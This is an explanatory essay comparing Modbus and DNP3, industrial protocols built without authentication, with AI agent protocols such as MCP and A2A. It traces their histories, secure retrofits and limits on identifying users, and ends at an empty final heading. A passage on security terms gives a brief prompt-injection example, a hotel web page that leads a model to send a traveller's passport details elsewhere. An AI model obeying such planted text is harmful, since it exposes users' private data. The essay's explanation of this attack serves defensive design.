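# What industrial protocols built without authentication teach designers of AI agent interfaces

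## What do industrial protocols and AI agent protocols have in common?

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange. It specifies which fields a message has, what order they come in, and what the receiver does in reply. Industrial protocols such as Modbus and DNP3 carry readings and commands between control centres and the equipment in power grids, waterworks and factories. AI agent protocols do a comparable job for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software on someone's behalf. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. AI applications use it to find and use outside tools.

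Both kinds of protocol let one program make another program act. Modbus dates from 1979, and a device that follows its original rules carries out any correctly formed command, whoever sent it. A secure version came in 2018. The first version of MCP did not require a check on the sender either, although later revisions have added a good deal of security. The older protocols therefore offer decades of evidence to designers of agent protocols, who must now decide how much security to build into the messages from the start.

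### Control centres and PLCs

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps and valves. It runs its own control program in a loop, so the pumps usually keep working when the link to the control centre fails. Software at the control centre reads values from the PLC (the level in a tank, whether a pump is on) and writes values to it (a new target level, an order to stop the pump). Engineers call these computers and networks operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office computing.

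In Modbus, both jobs consist of reading and changing numbered places in the PLC's memory. The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b3* (2012) sorts these places into four tables. Two hold single on/off bits and two hold 16-bit numbers, and in each pair one table is read-only. A writable bit is called a "coil", and a writable number is called a "holding register". The control centre acts as the client, the program that sends requests, and the PLC acts as the server, the program that answers them. The protocol doesn't specify what the value in a register represents, so whether register 2 holds a tank level or a motor speed depends on the manufacturer and the plant.

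### AI applications, tools and other agents

MCP has the same split between client and server, with one more layer on the client's side. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. The MCP client is a component inside the host that sends requests to run tools. The MCP server is a separate program that offers tools, such as one that searches a mailbox or queries a database. Some servers run on the user's computer, where the host starts them, while others are remote and clients reach them over the web.

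An exchange begins when the client requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The host gives this list to its language model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back into the text that the model reads. Because the model picks the tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes them as "model-controlled". *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of an assistant that plans a trip from one short prompt. The assistant finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa rules, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary, which involves sending several requests that the person didn't write.

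Model Context Protocol already has a large installed base, meaning the devices and programs in use that support a given version of a protocol. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Agents use MCP to call tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to find each other and hand over tasks. An A2A agent can send or accept tasks, and one that accepts them publishes a description of its skills so that others can find it. An MCP call names one function and its inputs, whereas an A2A task describes what the sender wants done and leaves the receiving agent to work out how to do it, perhaps with its own MCP calls. Both protocols involve delegation, where one party gives another limited authority to act for it, but a chain of agents can pass that authority on several times before one of them carries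 out the task.

### The security terms

Suppose a secretary writes to a travel agency to book a flight for her manager. Authentication means checking that the secretary really sent the message. Authorization means deciding whether she may do what it asks, such as charge a business-class ticket to the company. An agency that only authenticates her could still let her spend more than the company allows.

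Signing adds a cryptographic check that shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, so the recipient can detect a changed travel date. The check can use a secret key that both sides share or one that only the sender holds. Encryption makes the message unreadable to anyone without the key. This keeps the manager's itinerary private but doesn't by itself prove who wrote the request. An audit record shows who did what, for whom, when and with whose approval, which helps the company investigate a ticket that nobody remembers ordering.

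TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting and authenticating internet connections, protects a message between the two ends of one connection. After the receiver decrypts the message, nothing in the text shows that it travelled securely.

A certificate is a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a named device, person or organisation. On the ordinary web, only the server presents a certificate, but in the secure version of Modbus, both the client and the server have one. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describe this version as traditional Modbus inside TLS.

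OAuth is the web standard for letting a program act on a user's account with another service without giving the program the user's password. The user logs in with an authorization server and approves the request, and the program receives an access token.

An access token is a string that a program presents to show that it has access. MCP's authorization scheme uses "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires or someone cancels it.

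A scope is a named set of actions that a token permits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives `files:read` and `files:write` as examples. A program that has only the read scope and tries to write should get a refusal that names the missing scope.

Unlike the secretary, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text in a document or tool output that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a line telling the reader to send the traveller's passport details somewhere, and a model that is only supposed to compare prices might do it. Authentication does not prevent this, because the resulting call comes from the genuine client with a valid token.

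### Two messages, field by field

In the Modbus specification's example, the five-byte command Write Single Register sets register 2 to the value 3. On a TCP/IP network, the kind the internet uses, a seven-byte header precedes the command. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) defines that header, and the header values below come from its sample request. The MCP example, from Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), is a call to a weather tool. It is sent as an HTTP request, the standard request format on the web, with a body of labelled text fields.

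| Purpose of the field | Modbus write (hexadecimal) | MCP tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Match the reply to the request | Transaction identifier: `15 01` | `id`: 1 |
| Identify the protocol | Protocol identifier: `00 00` | `jsonrpc`: 2.0; protocol version: 2026-07-28 |
| Mark where the message ends | Length: `00 06` | Left to HTTP |
| Pick out the recipient | Unit identifier: `FF` | Path on the server: `/mcp` |
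| Name the kind of action | Function code: `06` | `method`: `tools/call` |
| Name the target | Register address: `00 01` | `name`: `get_weather` |
| Give the value or inputs | Register value: `00 03` | `location`: Seattle, WA |
| Describe the sender's software | No field | `clientInfo`: ExampleClient 1.0.0 |
| List what the sender supports | No field | `clientCapabilities`: empty in this example |

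(Register 2 has the address 1 because Modbus counts addresses from zero.)

Through the seventh row, the two messages are much the same except in length. The receivers treat them differently, at least on paper. Before carrying out the write, the PLC checks that it supports the function code, that the address exists, and that the value lies between 0 and FFFF. The value check can never fail, because every two-byte number lies in that range. The PLC then changes the register and echoes the request back as confirmation. An MCP server must validate the inputs and reject any call that lacks a required field or whose HTTP headers don't match its body.

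The MCP rules on access are hard to reconcile. In specifications, MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason. The tools page states that servers MUST implement "proper access controls", the HTTP page states that servers SHOULD authenticate all connections, and the authorization page makes the whole OAuth scheme optional. A developer who reads only the authorization page could publish a server open to everyone and believe that it conforms.

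### Who, for whom, by what permission, and where is the record?

Someone investigating why a pump stopped or a file disappeared will want to know four things about the command responsible. Some may be in the message, and others may come from the connection. "Connection" here means everything wrapped around the message: the network address, TLS, and HTTP headers such as the one that holds the access token.

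| | Modbus write over TCP/IP | MCP tool call over HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Connection: an IP address | Message: an unverified program name. Connection: an access token, if the server requires one |
| For whom? | Nothing | Connection: the user who approved the token, if the server uses OAuth |
| Under what permission? | Connection: at most, a place on a list of allowed addresses | Connection: the token's scopes, if the server uses them |
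| Where is it recorded? | Nothing | Nothing, though the message may hold an identifier that helps to match up logs |

*A Role-Based Access Control Model in Modbus SCADA Systems* (Figueroa-Lorenzo, Añorga and Arrizabalaga, 2019) points out that the Modbus message has no mechanism for authentication or access control, a design flaw that even a perfect implementation would have. The PLC can see the IP address at the other end of the connection, and Modbus-IDA describes an optional module that closes connections from addresses not on a list. But an address identifies a place on the network rather than the sender, so anyone who can send from a listed address passes the check.

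MCP has a field for the client's name, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes it optional and warns developers not to rely on it for security decisions, because the sender fills it in and the protocol does not verify it. A server can verify the client's identity only if it requires credentials, such as the access token that a client using OAuth must attach to every request.

Industrial and agent protocols both give the receiver limited information about the person behind a request. When an operator at the control centre clicks a button, the PLC receives a Modbus write from the control software and cannot tell which operator sent it, or whether a script did. OAuth does better, because a user approved the token and the server can trace the call to that user's account. But the token shows only that the user once let the application in, not that the user wanted this particular call.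 This limit matters a lot for agents, because a call triggered by prompt injection looks just like one the user asked for.

Under the basic Modbus rules, a client that can connect may use any function the device supports, on any address that exists. An MCP server that follows the authorization scheme must refuse tokens issued for other servers, and MCP's scopes can be much narrower than Modbus access. But how narrow they are depends on whoever runs the service. The NSA cites users who gave the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, blanket access to their public and private projects.

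The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but an ordinary call has no field to show that anyone approved it. A server may interrupt a call to ask the user a question, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The server has no way to check that the answer came from a person, so it must trust the client.

Modbus has a function called Get Comm Event Log, but the Modbus Organization defines it only for serial lines, the cabling that predates TCP/IP networks. The log holds one byte for each message received or sent, up to the latest 64 messages. A byte can show that a transmission error occurred or that the message was a broadcast, but not who wrote what value to which register. Plants that want such a record have to keep it elsewhere, in the control software or a network monitor.

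MCP clients SHOULD log their use of tools for audit, and a call may include a trace identifier that lets an investigator match up the logs of several programs. The tool's name also appears in an HTTP header, so a gateway (a device or program placed between two parties to check, translate or record their messages) can record it without opening the message body. These features make logging easier but don't ensure it, and the NSA found that many implementations keep minimal logs or none.

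Most of the information a receiver has about who sent a command comes from the connection, and it can be lost when the command is forwarded over another one. When a Modbus gateway passes a command from a TCP/IP network to a serial line, the client's IP address is not passed along. An MCP server may act as an OAuth client of another service, as Zhou and colleagues describe, and may or may not pass on the original user's identity. A signature inside the message could survive forwarding, but neither plain Modbus nor the core of MCP defines one.

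Engineers added TLS to Modbus and OAuth to MCP without changing the commands themselves. But an answer that requires a new field, or approval from a person at the receiving end, may mean changing every client and server already in use. Which of the four answers can designers add later, and what are the consequences of waiting?

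## Why were Modbus and DNP3 designed without authentication?

DNP3's designers left authentication out on purpose. In the DNP Users Group's *DNP3 Specification* (2002), the group's technical committee recalled that they "purposely avoided dealing with this issue because of its complexity". Modbus is older, and we have to infer more of its designers' reasons. Both protocols began on private lines, where an outsider had little chance of sending a command, so leaving out authentication was reasonable. Manufacturers' later decision to carry the same commands over Ethernet and TCP/IP mattered more, because it took away the protection of the private line and nobody added a replacement to the message.

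### Private lines

According to the Modbus Organization's *What is Modbus?*, the PLC manufacturer Modicon introduced Modbus in 1979. A serial cable connected a single client to the PLCs it controlled. The client put a PLC's number at the start of a command so that the other PLCs would ignore it. The command had no field for the sender and hardly needed one, because only the client sent commands. To send a false command, an attacker would have had to enter the plant and connect a device to the cable, and someone who could do that could probably also switch off a pump by hand.

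DNP3 had to cover longer distances because electric utilities use it to run substations from a control centre. Westronic, a Canadian company that made computers for substations, developed it between 1992 and 1994. Ownership passed to a group of utilities and manufacturers in November 1993, according to the DNP Users Group's *Overview of DNP3 Protocol*. The link to a substation was typically a dedicated or dial-up telephone line, according to *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005), also from the Users Group.

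Crain and Bratus (2015), in *Bolt-On Security Extensions for Industrial Control System Protocols*, write that the protocols originally ran over dedicated serial lines between closed networks with trusted software. Mander, Nabhani and colleagues add that only a few trained utility staff had access to such networks. Dial-up lines made the networks a bit less closed than these accounts suggest, since anyone who learned the number could call.

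### Slow links and noisy lines

Utilities in the early 1990s considered 1,200 bits per second fairly quick. DNP3 sends ten bits for each byte (eight of data, a start bit and a stop bit), so such a link carries 120 bytes a second. The longest DNP3 frame, the unit sent over the link, is 292 bytes and takes about 2.4 seconds to send. Because links were so slow, the designers left out even a one-byte version number. A 16-byte cryptographic check would have tripled the length of a serial Modbus command that writes one register, which takes 8 bytes.

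The designers of DNP3 were much more willing to add bytes to catch accidental errors. Some earlier protocols had a bad reputation because a single flipped bit could make a device operate the wrong switch, and utilities wrote reliability requirements into their contracts. DNP3 therefore adds two check bytes to the header of each frame and two more for every 16 bytes of data, for a total of 34 of the 292 bytes in the longest frame.

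The sender computes these check bytes from the message with a public formula, and the receiver repeats the calculation. Noise on the line almost always makes the two results differ. But an attacker can use the same formula to produce correct check bytes for a forged command. The check bytes that DNP3 included to meet the utilities' demand for reliability therefore do not protect against deliberate tampering.

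### Simple and open specifications

Westronic had made its name by converting between hundreds of proprietary utility protocols, and it wanted one that the whole industry would adopt. It invited competitors into the users' group and took no money for the specification. A utility could then buy its control-centre computers from one company and its substation computers from another. DNP3 became the most widely used utility protocol in North America, according to EPRI's *DNP3 (IEEE Std 1815) Secure Authentication Implementation and Migration Guide* (2014). (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute.)

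Modbus spread for similar reasons. The Modbus Organization offers the specification for free and says programmers who already have a Modbus driver and understand TCP/IP can get a network version running in a few hours. It cites analysts who counted over 7 million Modbus devices in North America and Europe.

Authentication would have made it harder for devices from rival manufacturers to work together, since they would have needed compatible ways to create, install and replace keys. This complexity put off DNP3's designers, and it was still a problem in 2014. When EPRI organised a test of secure DNP3 products from eleven vendors that year, the project first had to design much of the interface for managing keys.

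Success also made later changes harder. DNP3's users' group agreed that its general membership would have to approve any change that broke compatibility. The group shortened the name from "DNP V3.00" to "DNP3" to signal that there would never be a DNP 4.0.

### The same commands on a different network

Schneider Electric published a draft specification for Modbus over TCP/IP in September 1997. Release 1.0 followed in March 1999, with clarifications but no technical changes. Swales (1999), in *Open Modbus/TCP Specification*, wrote that everything from the function code onward has "EXACTLY the same layout and meaning" as in the older versions. Here is the earlier example, which sets register 2 to the value 3, in both forms:

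| Part of the message | Serial cable | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | None | 2 bytes |
| Protocol identifier | None | 2 bytes, always zero |
| Length | None | 2 bytes |
| Receiving device | Slave address, 1 byte | Unit identifier, 1 byte |
| Function code | `06` | `06` |
| Register address | `00 01` | `00 01` |
| Register value | `00 03` | `00 03` |
| Error check | 2 bytes | None |
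| Sender | None | None |
| Total | 8 bytes | 12 bytes |

Swales dropped the error check because TCP/IP and Ethernet have their own. One reason Swales gave for choosing TCP was that it "allows security features such as firewalls and proxies to be easily added". Schneider considered security but left plants to add their own around the protocol, so Figueroa-Lorenzo and colleagues are slightly unfair to Swales when they conclude that Modbus moved to TCP/IP "without considering security".

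The missing sender field mattered far more on TCP/IP networks. A serial cable had one client, but Swales told manufacturers that a TCP/IP device should always support several at once, even where only one seemed to make sense, so that a client could reconnect quickly after a lost reply. This was sensible advice for reliability, but it also meant that a PLC would take commands from any computer that could reach it, unless the plant blocked access.

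Older serial devices could also be connected to TCP/IP networks. Swales expected plants to use "blind" gateways that convert between TCP/IP and serial Modbus, and the Modbus Organization points owners of existing devices to such gateways. A PLC installed on a private cable in the 1980s could therefore become reachable from the office network, or even from the internet, without any change to the PLC. The Modbus Organization presents this reach as an advantage, and one of its examples is a maintenance engineer who logs on to the plant's control system from home. Vendors likewise began to put DNP3 frames inside TCP/IP packets.

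In *MODBUS Application Protocol* (2002), Dube and Camerini of Schneider described Modbus/TCP for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Their outline of a server program includes no check on who sent a message. In their two-sentence security section, they wrote that the document probably raised no security issues "not already endemic to MODBUS communications", and then that Modbus/TCP "is not inherently secure". The first sentence is fair as a description of the messages, which had not changed. But the security had come from the cable, and a plant lost that protection when it moved to TCP/IP.

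Schneider had a good opportunity to add authentication in 1997, because devices needed new software for TCP/IP anyway. The new header could also have identified a secure variant, since Modbus uses only the value zero in the protocol identifier, and Dube and Camerini describe the other values as reserved for extensions.

On the other hand, Swales wrote that "disruption to existing implementations must be avoided", and the serial PLCs behind gateways had no way to check a signature, although a gateway could have checked it for them. The hardware was also weak. Schneider tested Modbus/TCP on a PLC whose processor managed about 3 million instructions per second, compared with 700 million for a 500 MHz Pentium PC. Setting up encrypted connections would probably have been very slow on that PLC, but a check based on a shared secret key takes much less computation. The case for leaving authentication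 out was much weaker than in 1979, but it still had some merit.

### How long the secure versions took

Sources disagree about when Modbus moved to TCP/IP. *Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2022) gives 2006, the year of Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification*, but that document is a later revision, and Schneider's draft dates from 1997. Sources also differ by three years on the original protocol, which Automation World's *Modbus Provides Simple, Low-Cost Ethernet Communication* (2003) dates to 1976 and the Modbus Organization dates to 1979.

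For DNP3, Dahlmanns and colleagues list only one year, 2014, which seems to cover both IP and TLS. But DNP3 was certainly running over IP before then. The DNP Users Group listed a specification for local and wide area networks in November 2002, and the IEEE's DNP3 standard (2012) has a chapter on IP networking.

The remaining dates in the table come from Dahlmanns and colleagues. The table also includes two more protocols. IEC 60870-5-101 is an international protocol for electric utilities, built on the same basic research as DNP3, and IEC 60870-5-104 is its version for IP networks. EtherNet/IP is Rockwell Automation's protocol for factory equipment. Dahlmanns and colleagues list no serial version of it.

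| Protocol | Serial | IP | TLS | Years from serial to IP | Years from IP to TLS | Years from serial to TLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 1979 | 1997 (draft), 1999 (release 1.0) | 2018 | 18–20 | 19–21 | 39 |
| DNP3 | 1993 | 2002 or earlier | 2014 | 9 or fewer | 12 or more | 21 |
| IEC 60870-5-101/104 | 1995 | 2000 | 2014 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| EtherNet/IP | None | 2001 | 2015 | n/a | 14 | n/a |

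The most worrying gap is between a protocol's move to IP and its adoption of TLS, because commands could travel over shared networks during those years while the specifications offered no TLS protection. The gap lasted at least 12 years for every protocol in the table and about two decades for Modbus. TLS 1.0 came out in January 1999, two months before the final Modbus/TCP specification, so the lack of a suitable standard doesn't explain the delay.

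DNP3's row in the table somewhat understates its security. The 2012 IEEE standard also has a chapter on secure authentication, which adds checks to DNP3's own messages and so does not depend on TLS.

### "Insecure by design"

Anyone who followed the technical literature could have known about the problem by 2002. In the same month as Dube and Camerini's document, Cupps (2002) warned in *Process Control Protection Mechanisms* that connecting process controls to IP networks had saved manufacturers money but added safety risks and security vulnerabilities. That November, the DNP Users Group noted that DNP3 lacked access security and hoped to add it "without completely re-writing the protocol".

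Security specialists came to call such devices "insecure by design" because their makers built them to accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network. A software update can fix a programming error, but this flaw is in the protocol's specification, so the remedy has to be a different protocol or a barrier in front of the PLC.

In 2012, security researchers presented Project Basecamp at S4, a conference on industrial security, and demonstrated the flaw on PLCs. They also released their demonstrations as modules for a widely used security testing tool so that others could repeat them. After that, manufacturers and plant owners could hardly call the risk theoretical. The Modbus Organization did not release a version of Modbus with TLS until October 2018.

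## How do the later secure versions work, and where did they fall short?

The DNP Users Group secured DNP3 by adding messages to the protocol that let a device require the sender of an important command to authenticate. The Modbus Organization left the Modbus message unchanged and put it inside TLS. Both methods stop a stranger on the network from operating a pump or a breaker. But the device still can't reliably identify the person who gave the order, and both methods leave optional some checks that a plant would probably want.

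### A challenge for each critical command

DNP3 calls the control-centre computer the master and the device in the field the outstation. DNP3 Secure Authentication, which first appeared in 2007, relies on a secret key that the two share. Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner (2017), in *Secure Authentication in the Grid*, describe the exchange in four steps:

1. The master sends a critical command, such as an order to open a circuit breaker. The outstation does not act on it yet.
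2. The outstation replies with a challenge, which contains fresh random data and a sequence number.
3. The master computes a short value from the challenge, the original command and the shared key, and sends it back.
4. The outstation does the same computation. If the two results match, it opens the breaker. If they don't, it refuses the command.

The value in step 3 is called a message authentication code and is typically 16 bytes long. Unlike DNP3's ordinary check bytes, it depends on a secret, so an attacker who knows the formula still can't produce it. An attacker also can't record a genuine exchange and reuse it later, because the outstation's next challenge contains different random data.

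Sending three messages instead of one is a burden on a slow serial line, so DNP3 has a shortcut called aggressive mode, in which the master sends the command and the code together. The code covers the most recent challenge, a sequence number that the master has increased by one, and the rest of the message. After every change of keys, the two sides must complete at least one full challenge and reply before they can use the shortcut.

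Each direction of traffic has its own session key, which expires after about 15 minutes or 1,000 critical messages, though a utility can adjust both limits. The master then picks new session keys and sends them to the outstation, encrypted with a longer-lived "update key". An attacker who steals a session key can forge messages only until the next change, but one who steals the update key can take over the whole scheme, so security depends on how well the utility protects its update keys.

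### What the code does not cover

Secure Authentication encrypts only new keys, so anyone who can listen to the line can still read every command and measurement. EPRI recommends adding TLS where DNP3 messages cross an insecure network such as the internet.

By Crain and Bratus's count, the standard requires authentication for only 21 of DNP3's 34 function codes, mainly those that operate equipment or change a device's settings. To save bandwidth, the designers left it optional for the rest, including the responses that carry measurements. This was a questionable choice, because an operator who sees a false voltage may send an authentic command that makes things worse. Crain and Bratus point out that false measurements played a part in several major attacks, including the Stuxnet malware attack.

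But putting the code inside the DNP3 message has a big advantage over TLS, because a simple converter can take the message out of its TCP/IP packet and send it down a serial line with the code intact. EPRI's 2014 test included a link that ran from a serial cable to an IP network and back to a serial cable, and TLS could have protected only the IP part.

This advantage disappears when a gateway reads commands and issues new ones. EPRI considered a gateway that receives plain DNP3 from the control centre and sends secure DNP3 to the outstation. The gateway has to treat the commands it receives as genuine. It authenticates each one to the outstation with its own key, and the outstation cannot detect that nobody checked the original sender.

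Old and new equipment can share a network, but a secure outstation won't accept critical commands from an old master. The master doesn't recognise the outstation's challenge, so its command times out. A utility has to upgrade both ends of a link, or put a gateway between them, to get any protection.

### From version 2 to version 5

IEEE (2010) included version 2 of Secure Authentication in standard 1815-2010, and version 5 followed in the 2012 edition. Versions 1, 3 and 4 never became part of the IEEE standard. With version 2, a utility had to install update keys in advance and change them by hand, which for most utilities would mean sending someone to every substation. Version 5 added ways to change them remotely. It also raised the minimum length of the authentication code from 4 bytes to 8, made a stronger algorithm the default, and let outstations limit what a user could do according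 to one of seven standard roles.

Version 5 also fixed a flaw in version 2. DNP3 outstations can report a change without waiting for a request from the master, so messages sometimes cross in transit, and version 2 didn't handle every such case. The fix changed how devices calculate the expected sequence number, so version 2 and version 5 devices sometimes reject each other's genuine messages. The retrofit therefore had compatibility problems with its own installed devices within two years of its first IEEE edition. EPRI advised that masters support both versions and choose between them for each outstation.

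Products from different manufacturers worked together in EPRI's three-day test. The vendors completed 162 of 192 planned scenarios and found only two incompatibilities and three implementation errors. This is good evidence about the message exchange, but vendors often license the same software, and EPRI said only that there were "at least four" independent DNP3 implementations.

The test is much weaker evidence about keys. To save time, the participants derived each update key from the outstation's network address. They also emailed a user's private key to one another because they didn't have secure tokens to store it on. EPRI warns utilities never to do this. The vendors knew it was bad practice, but it shows that key handling was unfinished. The engineer who blogs as blytkerchan added in *Progress in DNP3 security* that almost all vendors had left out the standard's public-key cryptography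 and its support for more than one user.

### Why the outstation could not identify users

Support for several users was supposed to let an outstation give different people different rights and record who issued each command. Version 5 assigned each user a number and a separate update key. When Alice ordered a breaker to open, the master would use her key, and the outstation would attribute the command to her. EPRI listed this among the main benefits of Secure Authentication and wrote that it "ensures that individual users, not just devices, are authenticated".

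That turned out to be wrong, because the message authentication code depends on a shared key, and anyone who holds the key can produce a valid code. The master needed Alice's key to open a session for her, so the master, or an attacker who had taken it over, could send commands in her name without her knowledge. A valid code proved only that the master had sent the command and attributed it to Alice. blytkerchan's *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* explains that the technical committee therefore decided to drop the feature. The committee's February 2019 bulletin declared user authentication obsolete in version 5 and announced its removal from version 6.

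EPRI suggested that users carry their keys on security tokens, so that an intruder on the master would find only a default key with fewer rights. This would have helped while the user was logged out. Once the user logged in, the master would still have needed session keys to authenticate the user's commands, so a compromised master could have added commands of its own.

A real solution would have Alice's token sign each command with a private key that never leaves the token. The outstation, or an investigator months later, could then check the signature with her public key. Version 5 has an optional public-key mode, but uses it only to change update keys, not to sign commands. The designers had a reason to avoid public-key methods, since EPRI estimates that they often need hundreds of times more processing power than shared-key methods.

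The withdrawal caused little trouble because most device makers had never built the feature. According to blytkerchan, most didn't have to change any code. In place of users, the bulletin defines a "master-outstation association", the link between two particular machines. A utility that wants to know which operator opened a breaker must therefore rely on the master's own logins and logs. The same problem arises wherever an intermediary holds the credentials of the people it acts for, as applications that run AI agents often do.

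### A proof of the design and an objection to the code

Cremers and colleagues built a mathematical model of version 5 to check whether its design achieves its goals. The model covers the design's three parts, which authenticate commands, replace session keys and replace update keys. Earlier researchers had studied only the first part, so they could have missed attacks that use one part to subvert another. The attacker in the model can read, block, alter and invent any message on the network, and can steal some keys, though not the one that protects the message in question.

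They then used Tamarin, a program that works backwards from a supposed attack. It assumes that a device has accepted a forged message and looks for any sequence of events that could have led there. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, no such attack exists in the model. Tamarin proved three properties, for any number of sessions, in about a minute and a half:

- A device accepts a message only if the sender started out with the matching update key.
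- Each message that a device accepts corresponds to a different message that the sender sent, so replays fail.
- The keys stay secret.

The result also showed that a replay attack claimed by Amoah and colleagues doesn't work. The attack tries to pass off an ordinary reply as an aggressive-mode command. It fails because the authentication code in aggressive mode also covers message headers that an ordinary reply doesn't contain.

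The first property is weaker than it may sound. Cremers and colleagues could prove only that whoever sent a command began with the right key. They could not prove that it came from a particular named party, because outstations have no clear identities in the protocol. This is consistent with the technical committee's reason for dropping user authentication, that the scheme authenticates only the link between machines. The analysis also leaves out the public-key mode and assumes, as is normal for this method, that the cryptographic algorithms are unbreakable.

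Cremers and colleagues mostly asked for a clearer standard. Their most important recommendation concerns sequence numbers. The standard does not make clear whether a receiver must reject messages whose numbers fail to rise, and a device that accepts them would be open to replayed aggressive-mode commands. Two programmers could therefore follow the same text and build one safe product and one unsafe one. The researchers also wanted messages that change an update key to name the intended outstation, the standard to strongly recommend public-key cryptography, and the IEEE to retire SHA-1, an old algorithm with known weaknesses.

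Crain and Bratus had raised a different worry in 2015, arguing that Secure Authentication adds complicated new message types to a protocol that programmers already struggle to implement safely. Crain had seen this struggle in 2013 and 2014, when he and Chris Sistrunk sent malformed messages to DNP3 products and found faults in nearly all of them. A single bad message could crash a device's DNP3 software or send it into an endless loop. More than 80 percent of the faults were in the application layer, the part of DNP3 that interprets commands and data, which is also where Secure Authentication puts its new messages.

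A particular concern was the order in which a device processes a message. Ideally, it should verify who sent the message before interpreting the contents, so that a stranger can't reach bugs in the software that interprets them. Aggressive mode makes this hard, because the authentication code comes at the end of the message and the items before it vary in length. Programmers will naturally have the device read through the whole unverified message to find the code. The device could find it safely by counting back from the end, since it knows how long the code is, but the standard did not mention this. Some of the new message types also give the length of a field in two ways and let programmers rely on either, so two devices could disagree about where the field ends.

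The proof and the objection are compatible. Cremers and colleagues showed that the design works "if implemented correctly", and Crain and Bratus doubted that vendors would implement it correctly. Their doubt was reasonable, but the faults that Crain and Sistrunk counted were in ordinary DNP3 code. Those faults support a prediction about Secure Authentication but don't show that it had already made products worse. EPRI's short list of errors doesn't settle the matter either, because the vendors were testing whether their products worked together, not how the products handled malformed messages.

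Crain and Bratus still wanted DNP3 to have authentication, but in a separate security layer that would check every message before the complicated code processed it. Only someone with valid keys, rather than anyone on the network, could then exploit a fault in that code.

### Version 6

The designers of version 6 took much the same view. They moved the security functions out of the application layer into a separate layer that other protocols could also use. The accompanying Authorization Management Protocol is meant to fill the gap that EPRI's participants had to improvise around. According to blytkerchan, it lets a central authority enrol new devices and decide which master may control which outstation, and with what rights. Version 6 will also set up update keys without sending them over the network or revealing them to anyone.

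The committee set up the task force for this work in 2016, but ten years later the IEEE has not published a standard that includes version 6.

| Version | Where it is defined | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | IEEE 1815-2010 | Superseded in 2012. The users' group advises against new installations |
| 5 | IEEE 1815-2012 | The latest version in a published IEEE standard, but the standard has been inactive since March 2023 |
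| 6 | Planned revision of IEEE 1815 | In development |

The IEEE automatically labels a standard "inactive" when nobody has revised it within ten years, so the label doesn't imply that anyone has found a flaw. Still, a utility that wants to buy secure DNP3 today has to cite an inactive standard or wait for an unfinished one. In October 2025, a committee of the IEEE's standards association recommended giving the revision project until the end of 2027 (IEEE SA, 2025). The DNP Users Group's *Cybersecurity Program* page links to ballot documents from 2025, so the draft has probably at least come close to a vote.

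Even the name of DNP3's Secure Authentication v6 seems to be changing. In June 2025, the DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* listed a "DNP3 Security Layer" among current developments. Another copy of the group's list has "Secure Authentication v6" in the same position, so the two are probably the same thing.

### Modbus inside TLS

Modbus Security, released in 2018, avoids most of this complexity by using TLS, the same technology that secures websites. The current specification, Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), requires the Modbus message to stay unchanged. The 12-byte command that sets register 2 to 3 is therefore the same as before, but it now travels inside a TLS connection.

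The client connects to port 802 instead of the usual 502. (A port number tells a computer which program should receive a message.) The client and the server then exchange certificates, and each checks that an authority it trusts has signed the other's. If the client doesn't present a certificate, the server must end the connection.

The client's certificate can also contain a role, such as "Operator". The server reads the role when the connection opens, then checks each request against the rules for that role. The rules might let an operator change a tank's target level but not the registers that hold its safety limits. If the rules forbid a request, the server returns the error code for an illegal function. Plain Modbus already uses that code for functions a device doesn't support, so the client can't tell from the code whether the request was forbidden or unsupported.

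This is a sensible design, and it gives a PLC far more information than plain Modbus does. Its weak points are mostly in what it leaves to others:

- Role checks are a recommendation. A server that accepts any valid certificate and then obeys every command still conforms.
- Each manufacturer designs its own format for the rules, so a plant with PLCs from three manufacturers may have to write the same policy in three ways.
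- Encryption is optional. With it switched off, TLS still detects forged and altered messages, but anyone on the network can read them. EPRI mentions a legitimate reason for doing this with DNP3, which is that engineers' test equipment has to read the traffic.
- The specification does not require a device to close port 502. If the plant leaves it open, an attacker can ignore the secure port and use the old one.
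- The plant must find its own way to issue, renew and cancel certificates, and this work accounts for much of the cost of using them.

The role also describes the client, which is usually a program. The specification's sample certificate, for example, gives the operator role to a client named "ModbusSecurityClient". The PLC can verify only that a command came from an operator's workstation, not which operator sent it, unless the plant gives each person a certificate and the control software uses the right one for each command.

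The protection also ends at a gateway. An old PLC on the serial cable behind it receives a plain Modbus command without a certificate, role or code. The gateway can check the role before forwarding the command, which is well worth doing, but the PLC will still execute any other command that reaches it over the cable.

### CIP Security and OPC UA

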